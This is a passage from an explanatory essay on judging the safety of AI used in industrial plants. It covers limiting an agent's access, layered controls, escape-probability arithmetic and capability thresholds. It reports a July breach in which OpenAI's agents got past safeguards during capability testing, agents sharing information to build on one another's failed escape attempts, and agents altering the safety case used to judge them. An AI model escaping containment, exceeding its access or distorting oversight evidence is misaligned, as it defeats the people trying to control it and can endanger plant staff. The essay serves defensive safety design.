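Under the method, decision-makers should also be able to explain the case they are approving, predict how it would change if some evidence proved weaker, and say what they do not understand about it. The team devised tests of this understanding but did not run them. The exercise shows that people can work through the method and find problems with a proposal, but it provides no evidence that a real company would make safer decisions. The people who reported favourably on the method had also helped to develop it.

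An agent with access to a company's documents could alter or distort the safety case that people use to judge it, whether through a deliberate attack or ordinary unreliability. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the test results and the approved safety case where the agent cannot change them.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

None of this makes an AI's role irrelevant to its risk. But the role has to include what the AI can do as well as what it is for. The plant's report sorter could work in any of these three ways:

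| What the AI can do | Harm that one bad action could cause | What keeps the harm tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| Return "urgent" or "routine" to a fixed program | A dangerous fault goes into the wrong queue | Engineers read every original report |
| Edit records in the maintenance system | The plant also loses or corrupts work orders | The plant can also detect the change and restore the records |
| Run code on a computer connected to the plant's networks | The AI also disrupts any system it can reach | The networks also contain the AI when it tries to get out |

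The purpose is the same in all three rows. In the first row, it hardly matters that the underlying model could write software or search the internet, because the fixed program accepts only two words. The engineers can do an ordinary hazard analysis of those two words without understanding everything else the model can do. The best reply to the foundation-model objection is therefore that a customer can build a narrow component out of a general-purpose model.

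The reply depends on technical limits rather than instructions, since OpenAI's agents also had assigned tasks. OpenAI recommends giving each user or program only the access it needs (least privilege) and dividing networks into separate parts. After its package service was compromised, OpenAI stopped giving new research jobs a login that many agents had shared.

OpenAI also concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and recommends several independent controls to prevent, detect and limit an attack. The risk of an escape depends on the number of attempts as well as the strength of the controls. If three independent controls each let through one escape attempt in 100, one attempt in a million gets past all three, but with 20,000 attempts the chance of at least one escape is about 2 per cent. A flaw shared by the controls would make that chance much higher.

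Even the 2 per cent figure assumes that each attempt starts from scratch. Agents that exchange information can build on one another's failures, as METR found they did in July. An operator therefore has to count the agents running in parallel and control the channels between them, including shared files and services not intended for communication.

The limits also need regular testing. OpenAI warns that several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can open a gap in security. It recommends using AI agents to repeatedly attack an organisation's own protections. A plant's operators would want to run these tests on a copy of its network, because a successful attack on the live network could cause an accident.

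Finally, someone has to be able to stop the agent before it does serious harm. OpenAI linked the breach to its agents a week after the attack ended. That might be soon enough for an agent that can only draft letters, but if an agent can change valve settings, staff might have only seconds to act, and the plant would need an automatic barrier.

These restrictions make an agent less useful, because much of its usefulness comes from its access. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness, since some jobs needed web browsing or software packages. If a job needs wide access to systems that could hurt someone, describing it modestly does not make it a non-safety role. The barriers around the agent then perform a safety function, and they need assurance that matches the harm they are supposed to prevent.

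### When capability has to count as well as role

A capability threshold is a level of some dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, at which a developer requires stronger safeguards whatever the model is used for. Developers need these thresholds in addition to classification by role when a role's safety depends on a barrier that a more capable model could get through. For example, a sandbox that contains one model may not contain its successor, even if both have the same task and permissions.

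Thresholds also help when a developer cannot control the roles its model is given. A company that sells a model to millions of customers cannot check that each one has limited the model's permissions. If the model could carry out a major cyberattack from an ordinary account, the developer has to put safeguards on the model or restrict who can use it, because one customer's harmless use does not prevent another customer from misusing it.

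According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, AI safety experts said the July breach showed that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" threshold for cyber security. Because of the breach, Barrett and colleagues expect that developers of the most capable models will no longer be able to argue that a model is safe because it lacks some dangerous ability. Developers and customers would then have to show that their controls work against a model that has the ability, which requires much stronger controls.

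Checking a model against capability thresholds cannot replace analyzing its role. A model far below every threshold for dangerous abilities can still misfile a report of a stuck relief valve, while a highly capable model may be harmless if it can only return a label that engineers check. An operator therefore has to ask what could go wrong in the role and whether the model could get around the barriers that confine it to that role. The operator has to ask the second question again for each new model version, even if the role stays the same.

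Measuring capability can itself be dangerous. In July, OpenAI switched off safeguards to find out how capable its models were, and the tests caused the harm. A developer has to choose the sandbox before it knows the results, so it has to build one for the highest level of ability the model might plausibly have, and treat the test as safety-critical until the results justify something less strict.
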